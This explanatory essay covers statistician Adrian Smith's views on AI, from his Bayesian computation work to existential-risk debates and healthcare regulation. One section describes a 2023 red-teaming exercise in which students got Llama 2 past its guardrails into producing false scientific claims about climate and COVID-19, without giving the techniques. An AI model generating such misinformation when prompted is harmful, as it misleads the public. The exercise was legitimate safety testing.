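# Sir Adrian Smith's public views on AI: opportunity, risk and public trust

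## Adrian Smith and the statistical view of AI

Sir Adrian Smith (born 1946) is a British statistician, not an AI researcher in the usual sense. He ran the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, from 2018 to 2023, and was president of the Royal Society, the UK's academy of sciences, from November 2020 to December 2025. He held both posts at once for more than two years, during which OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. His scientific reputation comes from Bayesian statistics, and in particular from making it workable on a computer. Bayesian statisticians start with a probability for each hypothesis and revise it as evidence arrives.

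Smith took his doctorate at University College London in 1972 under Dennis Lindley, one of the main British advocates of the Bayesian approach. He was professor of statistics at Nottingham from 1977 to 1990 and then moved to Imperial College London. From 1998 he mostly ran institutions, leading Queen Mary, University of London, until 2008 and the University of London from 2012. In between he spent four years as a director general in government, overseeing research policy and budgets. He also led two reviews of mathematics teaching for ministers. While at the Turing Institute he sat on the government's AI Council. The council's role included promoting the adoption and ethical use of AI, according to AI Summit London's speaker profile, *Adrian Smith*.

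Ministers and journalists listened to Smith on AI because he had managed public science money and headed the two bodies they would most naturally ask. That experience doesn't show that he was right about any particular AI system, and his own technical work is not closely related to the systems that now dominate the field.

### Updating on evidence: a kidney example

At Nottingham, Smith worked with biomedical scientists on monitoring patients after kidney transplants. Mike West, then his PhD student, joined the project and described it in *A Conversation with Mike West* (Lopes and Ascolani, 2025) as his first serious involvement in real-world statistics. Doctors need to notice early when a patient's body is rejecting the new kidney. They watch the level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, but the measurements are noisy and a high reading can have other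 causes.

Here is how a Bayesian would treat such readings, with invented numbers. Suppose 5% of patients at this stage are rejecting the kidney. Suppose also that a high reading turns up in 80% of the patients who are rejecting it and in 10% of those who are not, which makes the reading eight times likelier under rejection. For 1,000 patients the sums come out like this:

| | Rejecting | Not rejecting | Chance of rejection |
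| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any reading | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| After one high reading | 40 | 95 | 40 in 135, about 30% |
| After a second high reading | 32 | 9.5 | 32 in 41.5, about 77% |

The arithmetic is shorter with odds. The starting odds of rejection are 1 to 19. Multiplying by eight gives 8 to 19, and multiplying by eight again gives 64 to 19. By Bayes' rule, the new odds equal the old odds times how many times more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

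After one alarming reading, the patient is still more likely than not to be fine, because so many more patients start out fine. The second multiplication assumes that the two readings are independent given the patient's true condition. If dehydration pushed up the first reading and the patient is still dehydrated the next morning, the second reading should have a factor well below eight. The invented 5% is roughly realistic, as *Diagnosis of early kidney allograft rejection* reports that 5.1 to 8.0% of recipients have an acute rejection within the first year.

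The real system tracked a whole series of readings. *Monitoring Renal Transplants* (Smith and West, 1983) used the multiprocess Kalman filter, which considers several possible explanations of the series and revises the probability of each as a new reading arrives. The filter gives a running probability that something has changed and indicates the kind of change. A companion paper, *Detection of renal allograft rejection by computer* (Trimble, West and colleagues, including Smith, 1983), applied a program of this kind to creatinine and urea readings from 28 transplant recipients and identified definite deteriorations in retrospect.

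### The Gibbs sampler

The kidney example has one unknown with two possible values. A realistic model may have dozens of unknowns, each of which can take any value on a scale, and Bayes' rule then requires a total over every combination of values. Mathematically, this total is an integral with one dimension for each unknown. Approximating it on a grid with 20 values per unknown takes 400 points for two unknowns and 1.28 billion for seven.

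West remembered the resulting frustration. The numerical methods of the time aimed at high precision in one dimension, while he and Smith wanted any decent precision in a few. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid recalls that when he and Smith organised a conference entitled "Practical Bayesian Statistics", the eminent statistician Maurice Kendall publicly called the phrase a contradiction in terms.

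By the mid-1980s Smith had a software package, Bayes 4, that could handle six or seven dimensions. The American statistician Alan Gelfand came to Nottingham on sabbatical to use it. Gelfand recalled in *A Conversation with Alan Gelfand* (Carlin and Herring, 2015) that Smith started him on a recent paper by Martin Tanner and Wing Hung Wong. A few weeks later, he said, David Clayton, a visitor from Leicester, pointed them both to a 1984 paper by Stuart and Donald Geman on restoring images, published in a machine-intelligence journal that few statisticians read. The Gemans' method, the Gibbs sampler, redrew an image one pixel at a time, choosing each pixel at random given the current state of all the others. Gelfand thought it was better suited to Bayesian inference than to images.

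Gelfand and Smith (1990), in *Sampling-Based Approaches to Calculating Marginal Densities*, made the case to statisticians. One of their examples shows how the method works. They had failure records for ten pumps and wanted each pump's underlying failure rate. Pump 10 had failed 22 times in 10,480 hours, which is a fair amount of information. Pump 7 had failed once in 1,048 hours, which is very little. Their model therefore assumes that the ten rates come from a common distribution, so that a pump with a thin record borrows information from the rest. But the scale of that distribution, β, is unknown too. The rates depend on β, and the evidence about β comes from the rates. The sampler gets round the circle like this:

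1. Pick any starting value for β.
2. Treating that β as true, draw a failure rate for each pump at random. For a pump with s failures in t thousand hours, the draw comes from a gamma distribution with shape α + s and scale 1/(t + 1/β), where α is a fixed constant. This is a standard curve, and computers draw from it easily.
3. Treating those ten rates as true, draw a new β from another standard curve.
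4. Return to step 2 with the new β.

The early rounds reflect the arbitrary starting point. The Gemans had proved that, under mild conditions, its influence shrinks at a geometric rate, after which each value turns up with roughly its correct probability. The user runs the loop several times and averages over the results instead of computing the big integral.

Gelfand and Smith used ten runs of ten rounds, about 1,100 random draws. The problem was small enough for older techniques to give exact answers, so they compared their results with those for four pumps, two of them chosen as worst cases. The curves were hard to tell apart. In another test, the true probability of falling below a certain point was 5%. A rival one-shot method using 200 draws gave 15% on average, while the Gibbs sampler, with ten runs, averaged 5.0% by the fourth round.

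The method made large models computable because it draws values for one unknown at a time. An eleventh pump adds one draw to each round, whereas it would make a grid twenty times larger. The paper examined six common families of statistical model and showed that these draws were available in each. Gelfand and Smith offered a method that people without specialist training could use. They said that expert numerical work might be more efficient, that the sampler converges slowly when the number of unknowns is very large, and that the question of when to stop it needed more study.

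They also freely credited earlier work. W. K. Hastings had published essentially the same idea in 1970, and the sampler was already widely used for image processing, neural networks and "expert systems" (programs that reason from stored specialist knowledge), but everyone seemed to have overlooked its potential for ordinary statistics. Later histories divide the credit in the same way. *Computing Bayes* (2020) credits the Gemans with making the idea clear and Gelfand and Smith with bringing it to the wider statistical community, and *A Short History of Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2008) treats the 1990 paper as the real start of intensive use by mainstream statisticians.

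Smith's other much-cited paper on computation, *Novel approach to nonlinear/non-Gaussian Bayesian state estimation* (1993), written with Gordon and Salmond, introduced a method for tracking moving objects, now called the particle filter. It represents a belief about a vessel's position, for example, as a set of random guesses and reweights them with every new observation. Gordon, Salmond and Smith tested it by tracking a target from its compass bearing alone. Cappé, Godsill and Moulines later described how the technique spread from tracking and computer vision to nearly all of signal processing.

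### From Big Data to AI

Smith made few early public comments on where this tradition was heading. In an April 2014 interview with Statistics Views, *My English teacher thought he could get me into RADA*, he described his advisory work on nuclear waste and military equipment as applying a "toolkit of thought about uncertainty". Asked about the greatest challenge for statisticians, he discussed Big Data, the very large datasets from sources such as DNA sequencing, and wondered whether the methodological questions of the past were "still relevant" to it, but didn't answer. He said that bodies such as the Royal Statistical Society had to keep reviewing how the world was changing so that they stayed useful and statisticians' expertise was not lost.

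Smith does not discuss AI itself in that interview, and his view that AI changes how science is done came later. He seems worried that statisticians might be about to lose their place to computer scientists. Gelfand was blunter in 2015. He expected that as datasets grew, the sampling methods would be usable on fewer and fewer problems. He also thought that much big-data work had a different philosophy from statistics because it searched for structure without starting from a hypothesis.

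Petros Dellaportas and David Stephens interviewed Smith about his career for the *International Statistical Review* in 2020, and Jim Al-Khalili did so on 7 February 2023 for *The Life Scientific*, a BBC radio series about scientists' lives. The strongest claim in circulation about Smith and AI comes from BBC Radio 4's description of the radio episode, *Adrian Smith on the power of Bayesian statistics*, which refers to a "once-derided approach to statistics" that "paved the way for AI". The BBC credits his "mathematical proofs" with showing that the approach worked on real problems, from improving the survival of kidney patients to tracking Russian submarines, and with opening the way to an explosion in machine learning (methods by which a computer finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by hand). These are the BBC's words, not Smith's, and neither the 2014 interview nor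 the 1990 paper contains anything like them.

### Did Bayesian computation pave the way for AI?

The answer is partly yes for one branch of machine learning, but mostly no for the systems most listeners would have had in mind in February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared.

Some of the BBC's details are imprecise. The theorems the 1990 paper relies on most, which show that the samplers converge, come from the Gemans and from Tanner and Wong. Gelfand and Smith contributed the synthesis, the worked models and the demonstration. A retrospective study of 28 kidney patients can show that a program detects problems, but not that it helped anyone live longer.

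The bigger difficulty is that, in this instance, AI research contributed to Bayesian statistics rather than the other way round. Gelfand and Smith took their central tool from a machine-intelligence journal, and by their own account people working on neural networks were already using it.

AI did later borrow methods from statistics, including particle filters and Bayesian neural networks. An ordinary neural network has one fixed value for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. A Bayesian one has a probability distribution over them, which makes it possible to measure how uncertain its predictions are. One way to fit such a network is to use sampling methods from the same family as the Gibbs sampler. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, want more people to use these methods, but concede that practical adoption remains limited and that current uses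 typically involve only millions of parameters. They blame outdated beliefs about how much computation sampling needs, and they have some evidence. In one experiment they cite, researchers used sampling to adapt 218 million of the 8 billion parameters in the language model Llama 3. The adapted model was better than the conventionally tuned version at recognising unfamiliar kinds of input (a score of 0.95 against 0.80) and slightly worse at predicting English text. Sommer and Rügamer accept, though, that only crude Bayesian approximations are feasible for models with billions of parameters.

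A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns from very large amounts of text to produce and process language, and developers train it mainly by gradient descent. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, sets out the procedure. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. A loss function measures how little probability it gave to the one that actually came next. The training program takes a small random batch of text, works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, shifts every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats with another batch:

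new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient of the loss

Training produces one setting of the parameters, 175 billion numbers in the case of GPT-3, and no distribution over alternative settings. A Gibbs sampler would have to redraw each of those numbers in every round, given all the rest, from distributions with no convenient standard form. Gelfand and Smith's warning about very large numbers of unknowns applies fully here.

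The weaker claim that AI grew out of statistics is much better supported than the BBC's. Minimising a language model's training loss is exactly maximum likelihood, the method of choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. The use of random batches in training descends from a scheme that the statisticians Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro published in 1951. But while language models draw a good deal on statistics, rather little of it comes from Smith's Bayesian side of the subject. R. A. Fisher, who made maximum likelihood a standard tool, was a lifelong opponent of Bayesian inference.

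Bayesian inference has returned as a standard for judging AI models. For a task such as guessing a traveller's preferences from a few choices, Bayes' rule gives the right way to update, and researchers can check how close a model comes to it. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026), language models further trained on the true answers to a flight-recommendation task fell short of that standard. Models trained on the outputs of an ideal Bayesian reasoner, including its guesses when it had little evidence, came close.

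## Opportunity and existential risk after ChatGPT, 2023 to 2024

Very few of Smith's statements about AI from 2018 to 2022 have surfaced, although he was running the national institute for AI. He appeared before MPs on 14 April 2021, and the House of Commons' record, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill (Second sitting)* (2021), lists him as a witness for the Royal Society, alongside Tabitha Goldstaub, who chaired the AI Council. But the hearing was about how a new research funding agency should work, so it is a poor source for his views on AI.

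This gap makes it hard to say whether or how ChatGPT changed Smith's mind. OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022, and his three main texts on AI from this period all came later, in March 2023, November 2023 and November 2024. The texts do show how he responded to the public argument about human extinction, which became prominent between the first and the second.

### The Turing Institute foreword, March 2023

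Smith wrote a foreword for *Turing 2.0*, the Alan Turing Institute's new strategy. He saw opportunities in medical diagnosis, in data analysis that helps governments spot security threats, and in algorithms that make businesses more efficient. He warned that the full benefits were "far from guaranteed" because of overpromises, misleading claims, bias, misuse and problems with transparency. He wanted people to solve these problems before releasing the technology.

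That is a demanding standard, given that OpenAI had released ChatGPT to the public four months earlier. Smith doesn't mention ChatGPT, but the institute does in the strategy's introduction, where it is mostly enthusiastic and suggests that such tools could complement people's jobs instead of replacing them.

Two of the five problems on Smith's list, overpromises and misleading claims, involve exaggerating what AI can do, so he was already worried about hype eight months before he used the word about existential risk. The foreword does not mention existential risk. That omission is weak evidence of his views, because directors write strategy forewords largely to promote their institutes, and the best-known public statement on extinction came two months later.

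### The Bletchley Park blog, November 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and two of the field's most prominent researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton is a Fellow of the Royal Society. In November the British government hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which Smith attended.

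After the summit, Smith wrote on the Royal Society's blog that ChatGPT had been a "gear change" and that senior people in the field, including some Fellows, had soon raised the alarm over existential risk. But he said much of the media interest in the summit had emphasised risks that "may, or may not, emerge". He thought people should separate reality from hype, because the hype could distract them from problems "that we know need to be addressed". He named digital privacy, bias in decision-making tools, online misinformation and the effects on work.

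Read strictly, Smith's claim is only that hype about extinction can crowd out other things. He doesn't say that AI could never cause extinction, or that the alarmed Fellows are wrong. But he also doesn't say which warnings are hype or how a reader could tell. He ends by remarking that AI's threats and sophistication "may not quite be on par with the pages of science fiction", so most readers would have concluded that he found the extinction talk overdone.

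Many people in British public life agreed with him. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee similarly called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers. The committee added that catastrophic risks, though less likely, could not be ruled out, a caveat that Smith's blog does not include.

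The Royal Society's position was more even than its president's. The Society and the other two national academies signed the British Academy's *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*. The four academies called it crucial to put systems in place for both the immediate effects of AI and "the longer-term concerns surrounding existential risk". They didn't use the word "hype", but they leaned towards the near term in one place. They argued that near-term harms could erode public trust and stop people adopting useful technology, so governments had to deal with them if everyone was to benefit.

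### The pre-summit meeting and the red-teaming exercise

The week before Bletchley, the Society had held an official pre-summit event, Science x AI Safety, for ministers, scientists and technology experts. Participants included Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, and Alison Noble, a vice president of the Society. Participants identified near-term risks and discussed how likely each was. Smith says the event fed into the discussions at Bletchley.

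In the afternoon, postgraduate students in health and climate science took part in a red-teaming exercise, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. Rumman Chowdhury and Jutta Williams of Humane Intelligence ran it, using Llama 2, an open-source language model from Meta. Within a few hours, the students got the model to produce false and misleading scientific claims about climate change and COVID-19.

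Smith was pleased with the exercise. In the blog he wrote that it was "possible" to produce such material, and a year later, in his 2024 address, he said the exercise had shown "how easy" it was to get round the guardrails (the protections that developers build into a model). Both claims may be true, but his account doesn't show how easy it was, because he doesn't say how many students took part or how often they failed. He also doesn't compare the results with what the same students could have written without a model, so we can't tell how much Llama 2 added to the problem. The exercise does show that people with some scientific training, and no special background in attacking AI systems, could defeat the protections on one widely available model of 2023.

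### *Science in the Age of AI* and the 2024 address

The Society published its report *Science in the Age of AI* on 29 May 2024. Research Professional News summed it up as a call for a "balanced approach", one that would celebrate AI's potential in research without losing sight of the challenges. The report is the Society's work, not Smith's, but he endorsed it six months later and gave his own summary of what it asks for:

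- better access to AI infrastructure, such as computing power
- AI tools that researchers find usable
- open science principles, under which scientists share their data and methods so that others can check them
- oversight, so that the use of AI is ethical and serves the public good

These four recommendations are about how scientists should use AI. As Smith lists them, none deals with whether the most capable systems could get out of control.

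Smith discussed AI in *Anniversary Day Address 2024 from President of the Royal Society, Adrian Smith* (Smith, 2024), which he gave on 29 November. It was the last of his three themes, after science policy and education. He said that AI could revolutionise many areas of science and act as "tutor, peer or assistant" to researchers, but that it also raised technical and ethical challenges, for which he gave the red-teaming exercise as an example. He said that some Fellows believed AI posed an existential threat to humanity and some believed its benefits would be "many, varied and rich". He thought this showed how uncertain cutting-edge technology is, and that the Society could help as a convener and a place for open debate based on evidence.

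In his address twelve months later, Smith dropped the word "hype" and the warning about distraction. He now described the people worried about extinction as one of two groups of experts, and put neither group above the other. He was still optimistic and still used misinformation as his example of a danger. He didn't withdraw what he had written in 2023. The occasion may explain much of the difference. In the blog he was commenting on a summit and its press coverage, while the address was a ceremonial speech to a body whose members disagreed with one another, and presidents don't usually use such speeches to accuse their own Fellows of hype.

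Smith's division of the Fellows is flawed because many people believe both that AI threatens humanity and that it will bring rich benefits. One example is Demis Hassabis, another Fellow, who runs Google DeepMind. Smith celebrated his and Hinton's Nobel prizes earlier in the same speech. Hassabis has built a career on AI's benefits to science, including the protein-structure system AlphaFold, which Smith's blog praised, but he also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. The actual disagreement is over how likely the catastrophe is and how much anyone should give up to avoid it. Smith offered no estimate of that probability, which is a little surprising from a Bayesian, though few people in his position have offered one.

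### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Smith gave no evidence for the distraction claim in 2023, and it could be understood in at least two ways. He could have meant that hearing about extinction makes people worry less about bias or privacy, or that it leads ministers, funders and journalists to spend less of their limited time and money on those problems.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the first version in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its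 benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. All participants then rated various outcomes of AI.

The existential-risk headlines did raise people's rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a scale of 1 to 5 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table gives the headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms. Any distraction from those harms should appear as a negative number. The P values in brackets are adjusted because the two researchers were testing many hypotheses at once. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as reasonable evidence of an effect.

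| Rating of AI's immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (under 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Only one of the seven estimates is negative, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third study didn't reproduce it. The only clear effect was in the opposite direction. In the first study, reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm as well. Participants in the third study thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. The evidence is therefore against Smith if he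 meant that alarming headlines make the public forget about bias and privacy.

The negative estimate comes from the only study with British participants, and the follow-up that failed to reproduce it used only Americans. This may well be chance, but nobody has ruled out a small effect in Britain.

The bigger limitation is that participants can give every risk in the table a 9, so the ratings don't capture the trade-offs a minister with limited time has to make. The second version of the distraction claim is about trade-offs of that kind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

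Smith's blog contains some evidence on this second version, but it doesn't help his case much. In the weeks when extinction was getting the most attention, the government made a meeting on near-term risks part of its official programme. Smith also noted with satisfaction that President Biden had just signed an executive order emphasising red teaming and privacy-enhancing technologies, both of which the Society had been working on. Alarm about extinction may have led governments to take up AI, and the near-term problems with it. That seems at least as likely as that they would have done more about those problems if nobody had mentioned extinction.

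### The case for taking extinction seriously

The statements Hinton has signed don't directly address the distraction argument, but the 2023 statement partly answers Smith. By putting extinction from AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, the signatories asked for it to be made a priority without asking anyone to drop the others. Hinton later went further. RTHK's *Over 700 leaders urge caution in super AI race* (2025) lists him among those calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that outsmarts humans, until it is reliably safe and has public support.

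A fuller reply appeared in one of the Royal Society's own journals while Smith was president. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) was answering a *Nature* editorial that called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday", not Smith, whose version was milder. Price first argues that people can care about both short-term and long-term risks. Regulators will have to deal with both anyway, and decisions made now may limit later choices.

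Price's main argument is about the burden of proof. The worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His yardstick is commercial aviation, which has about three serious accidents a year with about 100,000 flights a day, or roughly one in 10 million flights. He suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit for a technology that might kill everyone. In a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of human-level AI leading to outcomes such as extinction at 5%, which is 500,000 times Price's limit. If the researchers overestimated the risk a thousandfold, it would still be 500 times the limit.

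Price answers the objection that the 5% is a guess by arguing that risk managers often have to work with rough expert judgement. He says the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials behind them either. Another objection is that his principle would forbid almost anything, since one can always imagine a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. Price accepts that this is a reasonable point in general, but says it doesn't apply to AI because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny.

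Price's argument succeeds against anyone who dismisses the risk outright, which Smith didn't quite do. It shows that the risk deserves serious attention, but not how much money or ministerial time it should get relative to, say, biased decision-making tools. It does expose the weakness in the blog. If the burden of proof falls on those who would set the risk aside, someone who warns of "hype" ought to say which claims are hype and why. Price also wanted national academies to stand back from the noise and remind all sides how risk management works. The convener Smith described in November 2024 would do the first but not obviously the second.

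### The Fellows' letter of September 2026

Paul Nurse succeeded Smith in December 2025. The Royal Society's *New President speaks out on challenges to science* (2025) reports that his first interviews dealt with matters such as research funding and visa fees. On 16 September 2026, 42 mathematicians among the Society's Fellows and Foreign Members sent him an open letter about AI. The Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'* (2026) reported that they expressed "extreme concern" about the pace of development and what it meant for humanity, and wanted the Society to declare an emergency.

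The signatories were responding to AI's recent progress in mathematics, their own subject. Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, quotes their statement that in three months the leading models had gone from about the level of a strong student to solving multiple open questions. According to a Ukrainian summary, *МАТЕМАТИКИ ГОВОРЯТЬ ПРО НАДЗВИЧАЙНУ ЗАГРОЗУ ВІД ШІ* (Коваленко, 2026), one example in the letter was an OpenAI model's result on the Navier–Stokes problem. The signatories reasoned that if AI could improve that fast in mathematics, it could do so in cybersecurity, autonomous weapons, biological and chemical agents and disinformation. They asked the Society to use its authority to inform the government and the media, but proposed no regulations or moratorium.

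The letter partly answers the charge that warnings about AI are hype. In *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*, the signatories state that none of them has any significant involvement with AI companies. The Oxford mathematician Ben Green (2026) announced the letter on Terence Tao's blog in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*. He wrote that people ask whether the warnings are just hype from companies protecting their interests, and that mathematicians can see independently that the speed of development is worrying. Tao, also a Fellow, supported the letter but was ineligible to sign because he had collaborated with the AI industry.

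This is better evidence than anyone had at the time of Bletchley, and Smith's remark about science fiction looks less reasonable now, but the evidence is about how fast AI is improving. Mathematicians can judge how good AI has become at mathematics, but they have no special expertise in whether a very capable system would escape human control. The letter relies on others to estimate the size of that danger, including AI executives who had put the chance of extinction within a decade at 10%. The signatories also listed disinformation, one of Smith's near-term risks, alongside weapons, and evidently saw no conflict between worrying about both.

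Almost 200 researchers had signed the letter by the next day, and Luckhurst later counted another 500 endorsements from mathematicians. There is no known formal reply from Nurse or declaration of an emergency by the Society. The Society did host a conference, *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, on 29 October, which about 300 people attended in person and at least 700 more followed online. Luckhurst presents the event as the response to the letter and doubts that it was what the signatories had in mind. However, Green was one of its two conveners, so the Society was hardly dismissing them, and holding a conference closely matched what Smith had said the Society was for. According to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*, Green opened the event by saying that there was potential for a golden age of mathematics but that "much of what we value is under threat".

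It is unconfirmed whether Smith was among the 42, and there is no known comment from him on the letter, so his view of it is unknown.

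## Evidence to the House of Lords in 2025: black boxes, regulation and trust

On 9 September 2025, Smith took questions from the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in what its chair called a valedictory session. The transcript, *One-off evidence session with Sir Adrian Smith* (2025), is the fullest known record of him talking about AI.

The peers mainly wanted Smith to look back on his five years as president of the Royal Society, and only a few of the 18 numbered questions touched on AI. Even so, his answers are a better guide to his own views than the Turing Institute foreword or the academies' joint statement, because institutions write such texts to represent themselves. He had to respond to follow-up questions on the spot, and he joked, digressed and several times admitted that he didn't know. But he was still speaking as the Society's president, and some of his offhand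 remarks may not reflect his considered views.

### When the data suggest the hypothesis

Lord Ranger of Northwood asked how Britain could make the most of AI in science while keeping people's trust. Smith began with what he admitted was a slight parody of the old method, in which a scientist sits in an armchair and thinks of a hypothesis, collects 30 pieces of data, plots them, and learns whether the hypothesis was right. Now, he said, in fields from cosmology to the genetics of biobanks (large collections of biological samples and health records), "the data is there to give you the hypotheses". In his view machine learning inverts the way one might do science. He found this exciting, and gave faster drug discovery as an example.

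Alan Gelfand, his co-author on the Gibbs sampler, had described much the same change ten years earlier and thought it had a different philosophy from statistics. Smith didn't discuss a problem familiar to any statistician: when what a program is looking for is rare, most of what it flags can be false. In an invented example, a program checks a million genetic variants for a link to a disease, and only 100 have one. If it detects 80% of the real links and wrongly flags 5% of the other variants, it will report 80 real links and about 50,000 false ones. A flagged variant has roughly a 1 in 600 chance of being linked to the disease. The arithmetic is the same as for the kidney patients, but the starting odds are much worse.

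The armchair scientist avoids most of this problem by committing to one hypothesis before seeing the data. Researchers who get their hypotheses from the data need some other protection, usually a far stricter threshold and a second, independent dataset. So "inverts" is a bit strong, because AI changes where hypotheses come from more than how to test them.

### The chess program and the surgeon

Smith was worried about black boxes. He asked how it fits with "our canons of reproducibility, openness and understanding" for scientists to use one to find out what is happening. He said nobody really cares that they can't tell how a program beats chess champions, but people might be more worried if a program were doing surgery and couldn't explain why it was doing it.

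Publishing more about a model can satisfy two of Smith's three canons without satisfying the third. If a research group publishes a model's parameters and training data, the model is open. It is also reproducible if other groups can run it on the same inputs and get the same results. It may still be a black box, because nobody can say what its billions of parameters are doing together.

How much the third one matters depends on what the model is used for. If a model's output is a possible drug molecule, chemists can make and test it just as well without knowing why the model produced it. A black box therefore does fairly little damage in drug discovery, Smith's own example of AI's benefits. It does more damage when the model's output is itself the finding and scientists have no independent way to check it.

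Surgery is less clear-cut than Smith made it sound. Surgeons already depend on general anaesthetics, though scientists only partly understand how they work. Doctors accept them because long experience shows how often they go wrong. Trials could likewise measure a surgical program's error rate, even if nobody knew how the program worked. The best argument for explanations is that a trial covers only the kinds of patients who took part. A surgeon who knows why a program recommends cutting in a certain place may notice that the reason doesn't apply to a particular patient.

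### A safety committee for algorithms

Smith then turned from surgery to regulation. He wanted people to be free to explore whether AI could produce "miraculous medical treatments". But he said Britain had had committees on the safety of medicines, and asked whether it needed one on the safety of algorithms for medicine. He left the question open and said it belonged to a much wider social debate than the Royal Society's.

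In other answers he was more worried about too many rules. He named regulation as one of two obvious barriers to innovation and wanted someone to examine each rule to see whether it held Britain back compared with countries that had no such rule. When Baroness Northover asked for an example, he chose agriculture, where he suspected that rules prompted by fears about human genetics were blocking useful work. He didn't name any AI rule that was doing harm. At the end of the session, the chair asked what the committee should investigate next, and Smith suggested education and critical thinking, then the balance between regulation and innovation.

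Seventeen days later, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) launched a body to examine a similar question. The timing is probably a coincidence, since the agency could hardly have organised this in response to him so quickly. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* describes the commission as an expert advisory body without statutory powers. The commission advises on what the rules should be, whereas the kind of safety committee Smith had in mind would presumably judge individual products.

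The commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, and according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026), 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework was enough to ensure safety and performance. People who answer such calls usually have a stake or a grievance, so this is not a measure of public opinion. The commission reported on 10 September 2026, a year and a day after Smith's evidence. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) lists its main proposals:

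- staged authorisation, similar to the L-plates that learner drivers display, under which a new model works with close supervision and tight limits until it has shown that it is safe in practice
- monitoring of AI devices throughout their working lives
- a way for the public to look up safety information about a particular device, including adverse incidents
- stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA

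The first two proposals show a limit of Smith's comparison with medicines. A pill keeps the same formula after approval, but Neil Lawrence, the Cambridge professor who chaired the commission's technology group, said that generative AI can behave differently in different circumstances and can evolve after deployment. He concluded that regulators can't rely on approving it only once. All four proposals depend mainly on watching what a system does, and none requires anyone to see inside the black box. This fits the views of 78 members of the public who took part in workshops for the commission. They put accuracy first and treated human oversight as a critical condition.

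Smith spoke of a balance, as if more regulation meant less innovation. ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) calls that a false dichotomy and argues that much innovation can't happen without trustworthy institutions to regulate and evaluate AI. This argument has some merit in medicine. Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, said that gaps in the rules had kept AI from fulfilling its potential in his field. But the agricultural rules Smith complained about could still be an obstacle, and it is sensible to consider each rule separately, as he proposed. The commission's ideas are also untested, and its *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026) came out with a government response still to follow.

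### Grant applications and peer review

Smith had few reservations about using AI for paperwork. The chair asked whether AI would increasingly engineer grant applications. Smith said "bring it on" if a brilliant academic could feed a few sentences to a chatbot and get on with the research while it wrote the application. He compared this to software that writes up a GP's notes while the doctor mutters. He added that people employed to do that work were "going to get very nervous".

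He also saw considerable potential for using AI to triage papers for peer review, sorting them before human experts read them. His advice was to "suck it and see". Peer review depends on academics reading each other's work unpaid, and he said the system was "almost breaking down" because fewer were willing to do it. To assess a 300-page paper in pure mathematics, someone might have to give up a year of their own career.

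Smith didn't connect the two answers, but they are in tension. Suppose a scheme can fund 100 grants and gets 500 applications. If chatbots make applying so easy that it gets 1,000, the success rate falls from 20% to 10% and reviewers have twice as much to read, but the scheme funds no more research. Writing and editing documents is already the most common use of generative AI in Britain, reported by 58% of users in a survey by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026). That figure doesn't measure reviewers' workloads, but it suggests that academics won't be slow to accept Smith's invitation.

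AI triage could handle some of the extra work, but it would bring back the black box problem. Applicants rejected by a program at the first stage will want to know why, and if no human reads the rejected applications, nobody will find out which good ones the program missed.

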